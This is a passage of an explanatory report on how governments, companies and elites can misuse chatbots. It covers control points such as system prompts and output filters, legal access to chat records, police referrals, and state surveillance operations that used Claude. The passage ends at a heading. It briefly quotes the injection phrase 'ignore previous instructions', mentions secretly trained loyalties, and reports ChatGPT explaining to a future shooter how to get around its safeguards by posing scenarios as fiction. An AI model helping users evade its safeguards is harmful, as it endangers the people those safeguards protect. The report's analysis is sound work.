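# Misuse of conversational AI by governments, companies and elites, and the institutions that can limit it

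## Who controls a chatbot and where that control can be abused

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a program that answers in ordinary language and keeps track of the conversation. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek run on large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to continue any text they are given. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters and talk about their health, money and personal problems. AI products gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, according to a Microsoft count quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

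A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the leading models. The developer is the company that trains a model and usually runs the service. A deployer, such as a bank, a school or a ministry, offers or uses someone else's model under its own instructions. (OpenAI calls this customer a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator".) Governments can direct both by law and, as customers, can bargain with them. Any of the three can use its control of a chatbot against the people who rely on it, by watching them, shifting their opinions, or hiding facts and its own interests from them.

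### One question, from keyboard to storage

Suppose a tenant asks the assistant on her landlord's website how to contest a rent increase. The landlord, a company with thousands of flats, is the deployer, and the model comes from a developer she may never have heard of. Much of the answer was determined before she asked.

A developer's control over a chatbot begins with choosing and filtering the training data, the text the model learns from. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) rank data filtering as the most expensive method of control and the one that changes a model most deeply. A list of keywords is enough to remove one event or website, while removing a whole point of view takes a trained classifier, and either way the developer must train the model again from scratch. A model that never saw a fact in training cannot state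 it unless someone supplies it later. Governments influence training data through laws and through what they allow online. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models withheld information when researchers asked in Simplified Chinese, because censorship had already shaped the Chinese text available for training.

Customers who rent a model can see almost nothing of how its developer trained it. "The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" (Wan et al.) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The indicators and the list of companies changed between the two years, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but most companies scored in both years also lost points.

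The next stage, post-training, sets how the model behaves and what it declines. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second predicts high ratings for its answers. Other methods replace the raters with written principles. Whoever picks the raters or writes the principles decides what counts as a good answer and which requests the model refuses. Post-training costs far less than retraining, and a deployer with access to the model's parameters can also do it. Its effects are shallower, however, since later training can undo them.

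Some developers publish the principles for their models, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic does in its "constitution" for Claude. These documents describe what each company intends, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its text. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's framing overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model lies.

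When the tenant sends her question, the model reads it after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, prints a full system prompt that tells the model to keep replies short, avoid emojis, build on the user's points and propose next steps. A landlord could add a line about sending complaints to its own office. OpenAI ranks its fixed rules first, then its own system messages, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. If the landlord's instructions conflict with the tenant's, the landlord's take priority unless one of OpenAI's rules prevents it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* notes that users may be unaware of these messages and that "their goals may not align with the developer's goals".

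The system prompt is the easiest point of control to use. In July 2025 xAI deleted an instruction telling its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It restored a similar instruction three days later, and three days after that it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) could trace these edits in *Who Controls the Conversation?* because xAI publishes its system prompts. Most companies keep theirs confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them. They have some legitimate reasons, such as making safeguards harder to evade, but the secrecy also hides any instruction that works against the user.

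The assistant may then run a web search. The model writes a query, the search tool returns text, and the model uses that text to write its answer. OpenAI gives instructions in search results no authority, so the words "ignore previous instructions" on a web page should have no effect. The model still takes facts from the results. The company that connects the tool can decide which sites it reaches, and the owners of those sites decide what the model finds there. The tenant may see links to the pages the model used, but not a list of the pages the search left out.

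An output filter is separate software that blocks or replaces a model's answer after the model has begun or finished writing it. Either the developer or the deployer can run the filter, by choice or because a government requires it. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Usually the user sees only the refusal and cannot tell whether the model or the filter produced it.

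The conversation record then stores the text of the exchange, along with account details and anything the service has inferred about the user. The developer and deployer may both hold copies, and governments can demand them. European law lets users see part of the record. When Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people to request their data from OpenAI, the files contained names, phone numbers, every message with its time and the model used, ratings of answers, and uploaded documents. Companies still have fuller and longer-lasting access to these histories than users do (*Engagement-Optimized Care*, 2026).

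The highest level of control is deciding who gets access. The developer does this through accounts, contracts and a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do. A government can do it by banning a service. OpenAI's policy rules out mass surveillance in every deployment of its models, but several further commitments, including one to be open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, bind only its own consumer products. OpenAI "encourages" business customers to follow them. Decisions about access do not apply to an open-weight model once it is released, since anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. The tenant can read the published policy but not the contracts under which a ministry or another large customer uses the same model.

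### What counts as misuse

Misuse by a powerful actor is use that harms people subject to that actor's power and escapes the checks on that power. For example, a landlord that tells its chatbot to leave out the deadline for an appeal harms its tenants. If a regulator can read the instruction and a tribunal can extend the deadline, the checks are working and the landlord has only broken a rule. But if nobody outside the company can find out about the instruction, the landlord's use of the chatbot meets both parts of the definition.

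*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies to AI the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". On this account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a developer that could secretly rewrite a system prompt dominates its users even if it never does so. Misuse is narrower than domination because it requires someone to act. Distinguishing the two helps avoid mistaking a capability for a documented abuse, and does not weaken Hamilton's point that people need ways to hold the powerful to account before harm occurs.

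Ordinary crime differs in the second half of the definition. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write letters may ruin his victims, but police and courts have authority over him. However, a ministry may control the police, and a developer may hold the only logs that could prove a case against the developer itself.

Error differs from misuse because no one intended the result. OpenAI sorts risks into misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective; execution errors, where it understands the task but gets it wrong; and harmful instructions, where it does damage by obeying. An assistant that accidentally gives the wrong appeal deadline has made an execution error. Misuse falls under harmful instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such cases as ones in which "the technology behaves as its operators intend". OpenAI's wording covers only instructions from users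 and deployers, but a developer can give harmful instructions too.

Real cases can combine deliberate control with unintended side effects. After Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked, Grok's tone shifted, apparently through changes to its system prompt. Ball and Hackemann count this as a deliberate use of control. Grok's praise of Hitler, which followed some of the edits, looks more like a side effect. xAI blamed "unauthorized changes".

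It can be hard to agree on when a government's search of chatbot conversations is misuse. Detectives who obtain a judge's order for one kidnapping suspect's chats, and must later defend it in open court, are policing. A ministry that searches everyone's chats for criticism of the president is monitoring politics, perhaps with the same software. Whether that is misuse becomes disputed when a statute permits the search. Ball and Hackemann would still call it misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should consider whether power rests on a fair process, is accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and is exercised openly. Because laws can change for the worse, the model should also consider what these checks were meant to prevent. Neither test settles the cases between ordinary policing and political monitoring. Societies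 disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, so a police unit that watches for incitement in one country can look like political police to people in another.

A party that runs a chatbot under its own name to argue for its own programme deceives nobody, but the same instructions can deceive users when the assistant passes for neutral. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, on the ground that this keeps the change "transparent and legible". That is true when the user gives the instruction, but users do not see an instruction that a deployer writes into a system prompt. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in ChatGPT, but this does not cover its customers' products. Anthropic likewise expects Claude generally to accommodate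 deployers who want to alter its political even-handedness.

Disclosing that a chatbot is partisan does not always prevent abuse. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power does the most harm where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate, change providers or obtain a review. Users of an openly partisan chatbot would still face most of these conditions if it were the only one their government permitted.

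### Surveillance, manipulation and concealment

Surveillance means using a chatbot to learn about people so as to control or punish them. Manipulation means changing what people think or do through methods they cannot see and would object to. Concealment means hiding a fact from people, or hiding whose interest an answer serves. Each uses different points of control.

| Point of control | Surveillance | Manipulation | Concealment |
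|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | – | Extra weight for one viewpoint | Facts missing from the model |
| Post-training | – | Rewards for slanted answers | Refusals on chosen topics |
| System prompt | Questions that draw out personal details | A slant or a sales aim | Forbidden topics |
| Web search | A log of queries | Preference for friendly sources | Exclusion of hostile ones |
| Output filter | Alerts on users who raise a topic | – | Blocked or replaced answers |
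| Conversation record | Text, identity and inferences | Material for tailoring | – |
| Access | A tool for reading messages collected elsewhere | A writer for propaganda | A ban on rival chatbots |

Questioning a chatbot cannot reveal whether someone is reading the records, because reading them does not change the answers. Slant and omission do affect the answers, so an outside tester who asks enough questions has some chance of finding them. That chance is smaller when a developer or intruder has trained in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to favour one actor, that shows only in rare circumstances.

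These uses also strengthen one another. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) described how detailed data about individuals lets a system pick the input most likely to sway each of them. A powerful customer may need only access to a model to misuse it. A security service can have a model read intercepted messages, and the organisers of an influence operation (an effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) can have one write their posts. Such misuse can harm people who have never used a chatbot.

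### What differs from search engines and social media

Hidden ranking and targeted persuasion are older than chatbots, and Hamilton bases his case on advertising and social media. But readers can compare the links a search engine returns, and a social feed shows posts by many people. A chatbot gives a single answer, and nothing in it shows when a fact is missing. It can also suggest where the conversation goes next. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they studied. They counted merely answering a follow-up question as taking up a suggestion, so their measure shows who sets the direction of the conversation, not whether users changed their minds.

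Tailoring messages has also become cheaper. An advertiser on social media chooses which audience sees which prepared message, whereas a chatbot writes each person a new message in reply to their latest objection, for only the cost of a little extra computation.

Chatbots may differ most from search engines in what people disclose to them. Search engines infer much of their information about users, whereas people tell chatbots about their struggles directly. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, describes the resulting records as far more sensitive than search logs. Karnam and colleagues analysed some 756,000 exchanges from their 300 volunteers and found personal data in 22% of the exchanges and 35% of the conversations. Health was the most common topic, followed by finance. These figures are rough because a model did the labelling, with 79% accuracy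 on personal data in a hand-checked sample. They are probably too high for the general public because the volunteers were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each.

A chatbot's design affects how much people disclose to it. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which human-like traits increased trust and the disclosure of sensitive information. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of ChatGPT's messages with such traits, such as expressions of gladness or sympathy, rose from about 30% to 60% after mid-2024, while the way users addressed it barely changed. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* described telling chatbots things they would tell no other person, because the exchange felt private. But conversations with a chatbot lack the legal confidentiality of those with a licensed clinician,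 and a court can order the company to hand them over.

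## Conversation records and who can obtain them

A chatbot company can hand over only the data it has kept. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects users' messages, uploads, approximate location and payment details, as well as data from any other service they connect. If users link their phone's address book, OpenAI also collects the details of their contacts, who may never have used ChatGPT. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI added advertising history and interests to this list in September 2026 for people on its Free and Go plans.

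Assistants that act on a user's behalf can see more. At a meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy pointed out that a tool with access to email, workplace messages or a browser may see private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login details (Abdalla, 2026, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*). A government can obtain such data only if the company keeps it and can link it to a particular person.

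Companies also store conclusions about their users. ChatGPT can carry details from one chat to the next, and OpenAI estimates users' ages. OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics, but that promise binds only OpenAI. A detective or opposing lawyer who reads a year of someone's chats can often work out the person's health, faith or politics.

### How long records last and who reads them

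Retention periods vary a good deal between services. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic help pages, and ConductAtlas's summary of Google's privacy notice.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Longer exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
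| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 2 years for chats flagged as breaking the usage policy and 7 years for their safety scores; 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Gemini | 18 months by default, or 3 months if the user chooses | 3 years for chats that a human has reviewed, even if the user deletes them |

Companies hold on to chats that their safety software has flagged, so the chats most likely to interest the police can last longest. A court can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output for a copyright case, and users were angry to learn that the company was keeping chats they had deleted, as VentureBeat reported in *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

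Some people inside the companies read chats too. OpenAI lets its staff and contractors do so for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs every access. Google (2026) warns that human reviewers may review chats to help protect its service even when a user has turned off activity saving. On a business account, the employer's administrators can open an employee's conversations.

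Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over this practice. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's help page does disclose contractors' access and asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. The case may depend on whether such a notice amounts to consent.

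### Police demands under American law

American police can compel a company to disclose data in three main ways. A subpoena usually needs no judge's approval. To get a court order under the Stored Communications Act, police must show a judge specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to an investigation. To get a search warrant, they must show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, and must describe what they are looking for.

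OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a subpoena or court order for names, email addresses and payment data, and a warrant for the text of conversations. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Its *Trust & transparency* figures show that government requests for content are still few but rising, from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. xAI's policy, by contrast, requires only "appropriate legal process", which may be a subpoena rather than a warrant.

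It is less clear whether the law requires a company to insist on a warrant. The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and remote storage in mind, requires a warrant for the contents of stored communications if the company counts as a communications or remote computing service. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbots qualify. For more than 20 years courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a web server as electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end, and they have treated typed search terms as contents. A federal warrant served on OpenAI in 2025 cited the act, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied a template.

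Specialists on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) also thought the act probably covers chatbots, but conceded that its dated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. Even where the act applies, it gives a defendant no right to exclude evidence that police obtained by violating it.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, is a second protection. Its main weakness is the third-party doctrine, under which the amendment does not protect information people voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. If judges applied the doctrine literally, every chat on a company's server would be open to subpoena. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a week or more of location records from a mobile phone company, because the records were exceptionally revealing and people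 need a phone to take part in modern life. The panel argued that both reasons apply at least as strongly to chatbots. But *Carpenter* concerned only location records, and many lower courts have read it narrowly.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had used a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been near the building at the time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the location data was a search, even though it covered about two hours and Chatrie had turned on the tracking himself. The official summary compares location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers.

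A chat history is more like those emails than like location data, so the ruling greatly strengthens the argument for requiring a warrant. It does not settle the question, because the case did not involve a chatbot. The panel, which met before the ruling, also foresaw that when an assistant passes data through several outside tools, a court might find that the user has shared the conversation too widely to reasonably expect it to stay private.

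### From a prompt to a person

In a reverse search, investigators start with a piece of content, such as a prompt, and try to find out who wrote it, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with a suspect. The first known case involving a chatbot came to light in October 2025. Agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites hosting child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges. In one prompt, according to heise online's *Precedent*, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another exchange had produced verses about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

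The agents obtained a warrant for the account behind these exchanges, including its other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the request properly narrow because the agents had grounds to suspect one person, and hardly anyone else could have received the same long replies. By contrast, a search for everyone who looked up a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and delivery drivers.

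If OpenAI can find the single account that entered a given prompt, it presumably has the technical means to list every account that asked about a protest, an abortion or immigration status. Its policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, which would rule out such a list. But the 2025 warrant named no account, so the company evidently accepts a distinctive prompt as identification. Until a court rules on the question, OpenAI decides how distinctive the prompt must be.

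Google's experience suggests that demand grows quickly once a company complies. Geofence warrants came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Google then moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, so warrants served on the company no longer produce them.

*Chatrie* gives users limited help. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes serious doubt about whether the third-party doctrine can survive for digital information, including search terms. But the justices left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, so it is still unknown whether a warrant covering many unidentified people can be lawful. Two justices would have ruled this search unconstitutional because no judge supervised its later steps. A warrant for one peculiar poem would probably be valid under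 most approaches, but a warrant for everyone who asked ChatGPT about a demonstration would face the objection that it gives no reason to suspect any of them individually.

### Chats in private lawsuits

Private litigants can obtain chats without alleging a crime. In American civil cases each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery, and these can include chat histories. A teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction had to give up his ChatGPT conversations, and the defendants read them. In one he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. One of the boy's lawyers said the messages did not affect the outcome. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes the case and cites a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations in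 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is likely higher, since much evidence never becomes public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect chats in court as the law protects conversations with a lawyer or doctor. For now, OpenAI (2026) tells litigants that it may object to a request for data if they have not first tried to get it from their opponent, and it promises to notify users where the law allows.

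People with no part in a lawsuit can also lose control of their chats. In June 2025, in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The plaintiffs then won access to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that the conversations were private, and cited in its brief a well-known law review article on how often anonymisation fails.

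The court upheld the order in January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) explains that the judge reasoned that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily, and saw no duty to choose the least burdensome method, such as producing only keyword search results. Five months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court rejected the same voluntariness argument for location data. That ruling limits the police, but it does not stop a private plaintiff from using discovery.

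### How Europe differs

OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Irish authorities need a judicially authorised order to obtain any user data, including the account details that an American agency can get with a subpoena. Police from other countries must normally go through the Irish courts using mutual legal assistance, a formal and often slow procedure between governments. OpenAI can still choose to answer foreign orders directly where Irish and EU law permit.

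Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state send orders for data directly to certain online services in another. Lawmakers drafted it with messaging and storage services in mind, and its application to chatbots may be disputed. Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, obliges companies to collect only the personal data their purpose requires and to delete it when that purpose ends. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. European users can therefore argue in law that a company should not hold a record at all, as well as that it should not disclose it, but neither argument defeats a valid court order.

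### When the company calls the police

A company can also give user data to the police without being asked. OpenAI's privacy policy lets it share personal data with authorities if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or OpenAI's own terms. The warrant requirement for police who ask for a conversation does not apply when the company volunteers one.

The case for companies volunteering records to the police rests heavily on a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager there but did not alert the police, and she opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's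 ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told police about the banned account.

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California. OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's chats secret, citing Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. She noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives, which the two sides must discuss further.

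The chats are evidence about OpenAI as well as about the attacker. According to *Mother Jones*, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction. A company that cites a user's privacy in such a case may also be protecting itself.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT. The ruling addressed one company's argument in a dispute over secrecy, and other courts could decide differently. If they followed this ruling, police seeking chats would face one fewer legal obstacle.

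OpenAI now reports more people to the police. Under its April 2026 policy, it notifies them when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Software flags conversations and trained staff review them. The company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it did not disclose figures for earlier quarters, the number of conversations scanned, a breakdown by country, or the number of arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

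Referrals can help in individual cases. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The outcome of a Brazilian case is less certain. Police there held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. An investigator who lacks the replies cannot tell whether the user or the chatbot first raised a violent idea.

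The missing numbers matter because even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people when plotters are rare. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users (the figure for 2025) were planning an attack, and that a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 720 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct. Human reviewers would have to read a huge number of private conversations to find the dangerous ones. OpenAI's actual error rates may be much lower, and 200 referrals in a quarter suggest that its reviewers discard nearly all alerts. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the 200 were mistakes or how many plots the system missed.

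Preventing murders is a good reason to act on a credible threat that staff have already seen, and Tumbler Ridge shows the harm that can follow when they don't. It is a weaker reason to scan everyone indefinitely without publishing results. The same software could search for other topics, and OpenAI's privacy policy does not limit referrals to violence. A fixed list of grounds for referral, along with published counts of wrongful referrals, would allow the Florida case to go ahead while making it harder to use the system against protesters.

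### Chats as a source of revenue

Companies can also profit from users' conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, and the policy did not initially apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

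OpenAI personalises the advertisements it shows to Free and Go users, who can limit the data it uses for this. It says that it does not sell data or share conversations with advertisers. A lender could still reach people who have chatted about debt, without reading their chats, if OpenAI used those chats to choose who sees the lender's advertisements.

Advertising gives a company a reason to want users to disclose more. In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) argue that human-like design encourages this, because people who treat a chatbot as a friend return more often and tell it more, which gives the company more accurate data. These users may also be less inclined to support regulation of the company. The paper is a conceptual argument and contains no measurements of its own. Experiments do link human-like traits with greater disclosure, but it is harder to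 show that companies chose the traits for this purpose. Olof-Ors and Smit cite research that attributes such traits partly to training on human conversation. Either way, a company that profits from disclosure has little commercial reason to remove a trait that encourages it.

### Keeping less and locking up the rest

A company cannot hand over chats it has already deleted, so early deletion is the simplest protection. It also protects against reverse searches, however a court reads *Chatrie*. But a judge can suspend a deletion policy, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, so not collecting the data is safer. A company can also store conversations without linking them to an account, though a long chat may still identify its author.

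Short retention makes some dangers harder to notice. The Brazilian farmer allegedly made threats over two months, and a service that deleted everything each night would have had only isolated remarks to review. A company also needs some record of banned users to recognise them when they return. If OpenAI had kept nothing, the families from Tumbler Ridge would have much less evidence against it. Anthropic's longer retention of flagged chats is a compromise, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of the flags.

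Encryption protects chatbot conversations less than it protects messages between people. When two people exchange end-to-end encrypted messages, the company that carries them cannot read them. A chatbot has to read a message to answer it. The company can encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds, but ordinary servers still process each message in readable form.

Private processing is meant to close this gap by running the model in a sealed part of the hardware that even the operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. The user's device checks which software is running there before sending anything. If the system then discards the conversation, neither an employee nor a detective with a warrant has anything to read. Participants in the meeting that Abdalla describes warned that the protection depends on how a company builds the system. For instance, a company that controls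 the software could add a function that copies conversations out.

Safety software can run inside the sealed area and refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, but it cannot easily bring in a trained reviewer to judge whether a threat is a joke, a short story or a plan. If the software may send suspicious chats to a reviewer, those conversations can leave the sealed area, and a government could demand that the company widen the definition of "suspicious". Without that option, the company gives up the kind of referral that stopped the stalker in Florida. The same choice is starker for a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer, because no company sees the conversation at all.

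## States using chatbots to monitor people

A state can use a chatbot to monitor people who have never used one. It can give the chatbot messages, posts and phone records from other sources and have it pick out names, or it can have the chatbot write the software that collects such data.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September. Between January and July the company found and banned accounts that had used its Claude models for surveillance. It linked most of them to the governments of Mali, Iran and China, and one to a commercial vendor. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* notes that these users used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Anthropic's newer Fable and Mythos models.

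### From raw messages to a list of names

Monitoring a population takes roughly six steps: collecting data, translating it, sorting it by person or topic, scoring each item for importance or risk, writing a dossier on anyone who stands out, and choosing whom to act against. Machines took over much of the collecting long ago. Russia's SORM system, which records calls, texts and browsing histories, dates from the mid-1990s. But people still had to read what the machines collected.

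The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* uses Chinese censorship to show the limits of keyword filters. Software blocked the word *hexie* ("harmonisation"), a euphemism for censorship, so users wrote *he xie* ("river crab"), which sounds the same. The filter didn't catch the substitute, and social media companies had to employ thousands of people to find what it missed. A language model can often tell from context that a post about river crabs is a complaint about the government. It can therefore do much of the analysis between collecting the data and deciding how to respond.

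One Chinese operation, aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, used Claude for almost every step. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and the main targets were Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. Other software extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and profiled people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, cut off from their families or disillusioned. The operator singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom China's domestic security services could use as leverage.

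Claude then scored candidates on how approachable they seemed, drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. The operator, who knew no Arabic, offered payment for reports on the Uyghur units. Claude did the work of a translator and an analyst, and some of the work of an agent's handler. The operator still had to supply the intercepted messages and set the goal. Anthropic suspects that a human case officer was to take over from there.

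### Claude as the analyst

A Chinese religious affairs desk used Claude mainly to read and write. One operator ran four streams of work at once, using Claude to read sources in several languages and fill in Chinese-language templates. Each template covered a person's dealings with China, any scandals, and *zhuashou* ("grab handles"), a Communist Party term for leverage. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles, and an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans as an "evil cult". The operator also gathered floor plans of religious buildings.

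According to Anthropic, a single office was using Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts. An analyst who finished one investigation each working day would complete about 20 a month, so 2,000 would take 100 analysts. This comparison covers only volume, since a file that Claude wrote in minutes may contain more mistakes than one that took an analyst a day.

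Anthropic links three other users to local police and state security in China. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to track online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked it for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau documented its method in a manual, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

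The third user, a police academy student, used Claude to help with the last step, choosing whom to act against. Claude's output named 10 private citizens for what Chinese security agencies call "control". The measures ranged from intercepting people on their way to file a petition (a formal complaint to the authorities) to coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements and messages. Anthropic does not report whether the police acted on the list.

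Another Chinese operation, probably run by a contractor, used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrite each as a briefing for officials. The briefings put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes, and some recommended enforcement measures that only a government could take.

In Iran, an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to map the connections between accounts in a set of 155,216 tweets. The analysis listed 39 accounts belonging to the opposition and the diaspora. An analyst spending ten seconds on each tweet would have needed about 11 working weeks to read them all once.

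Private companies sell similar services. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time from people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Claude returned each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The finished reports were in formal Arabic, broke opinion down by Gulf nationality and included suggested counterarguments, so the customers were probably Gulf governments. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used its more intrusive methods on real people.

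### Claude as the engineer

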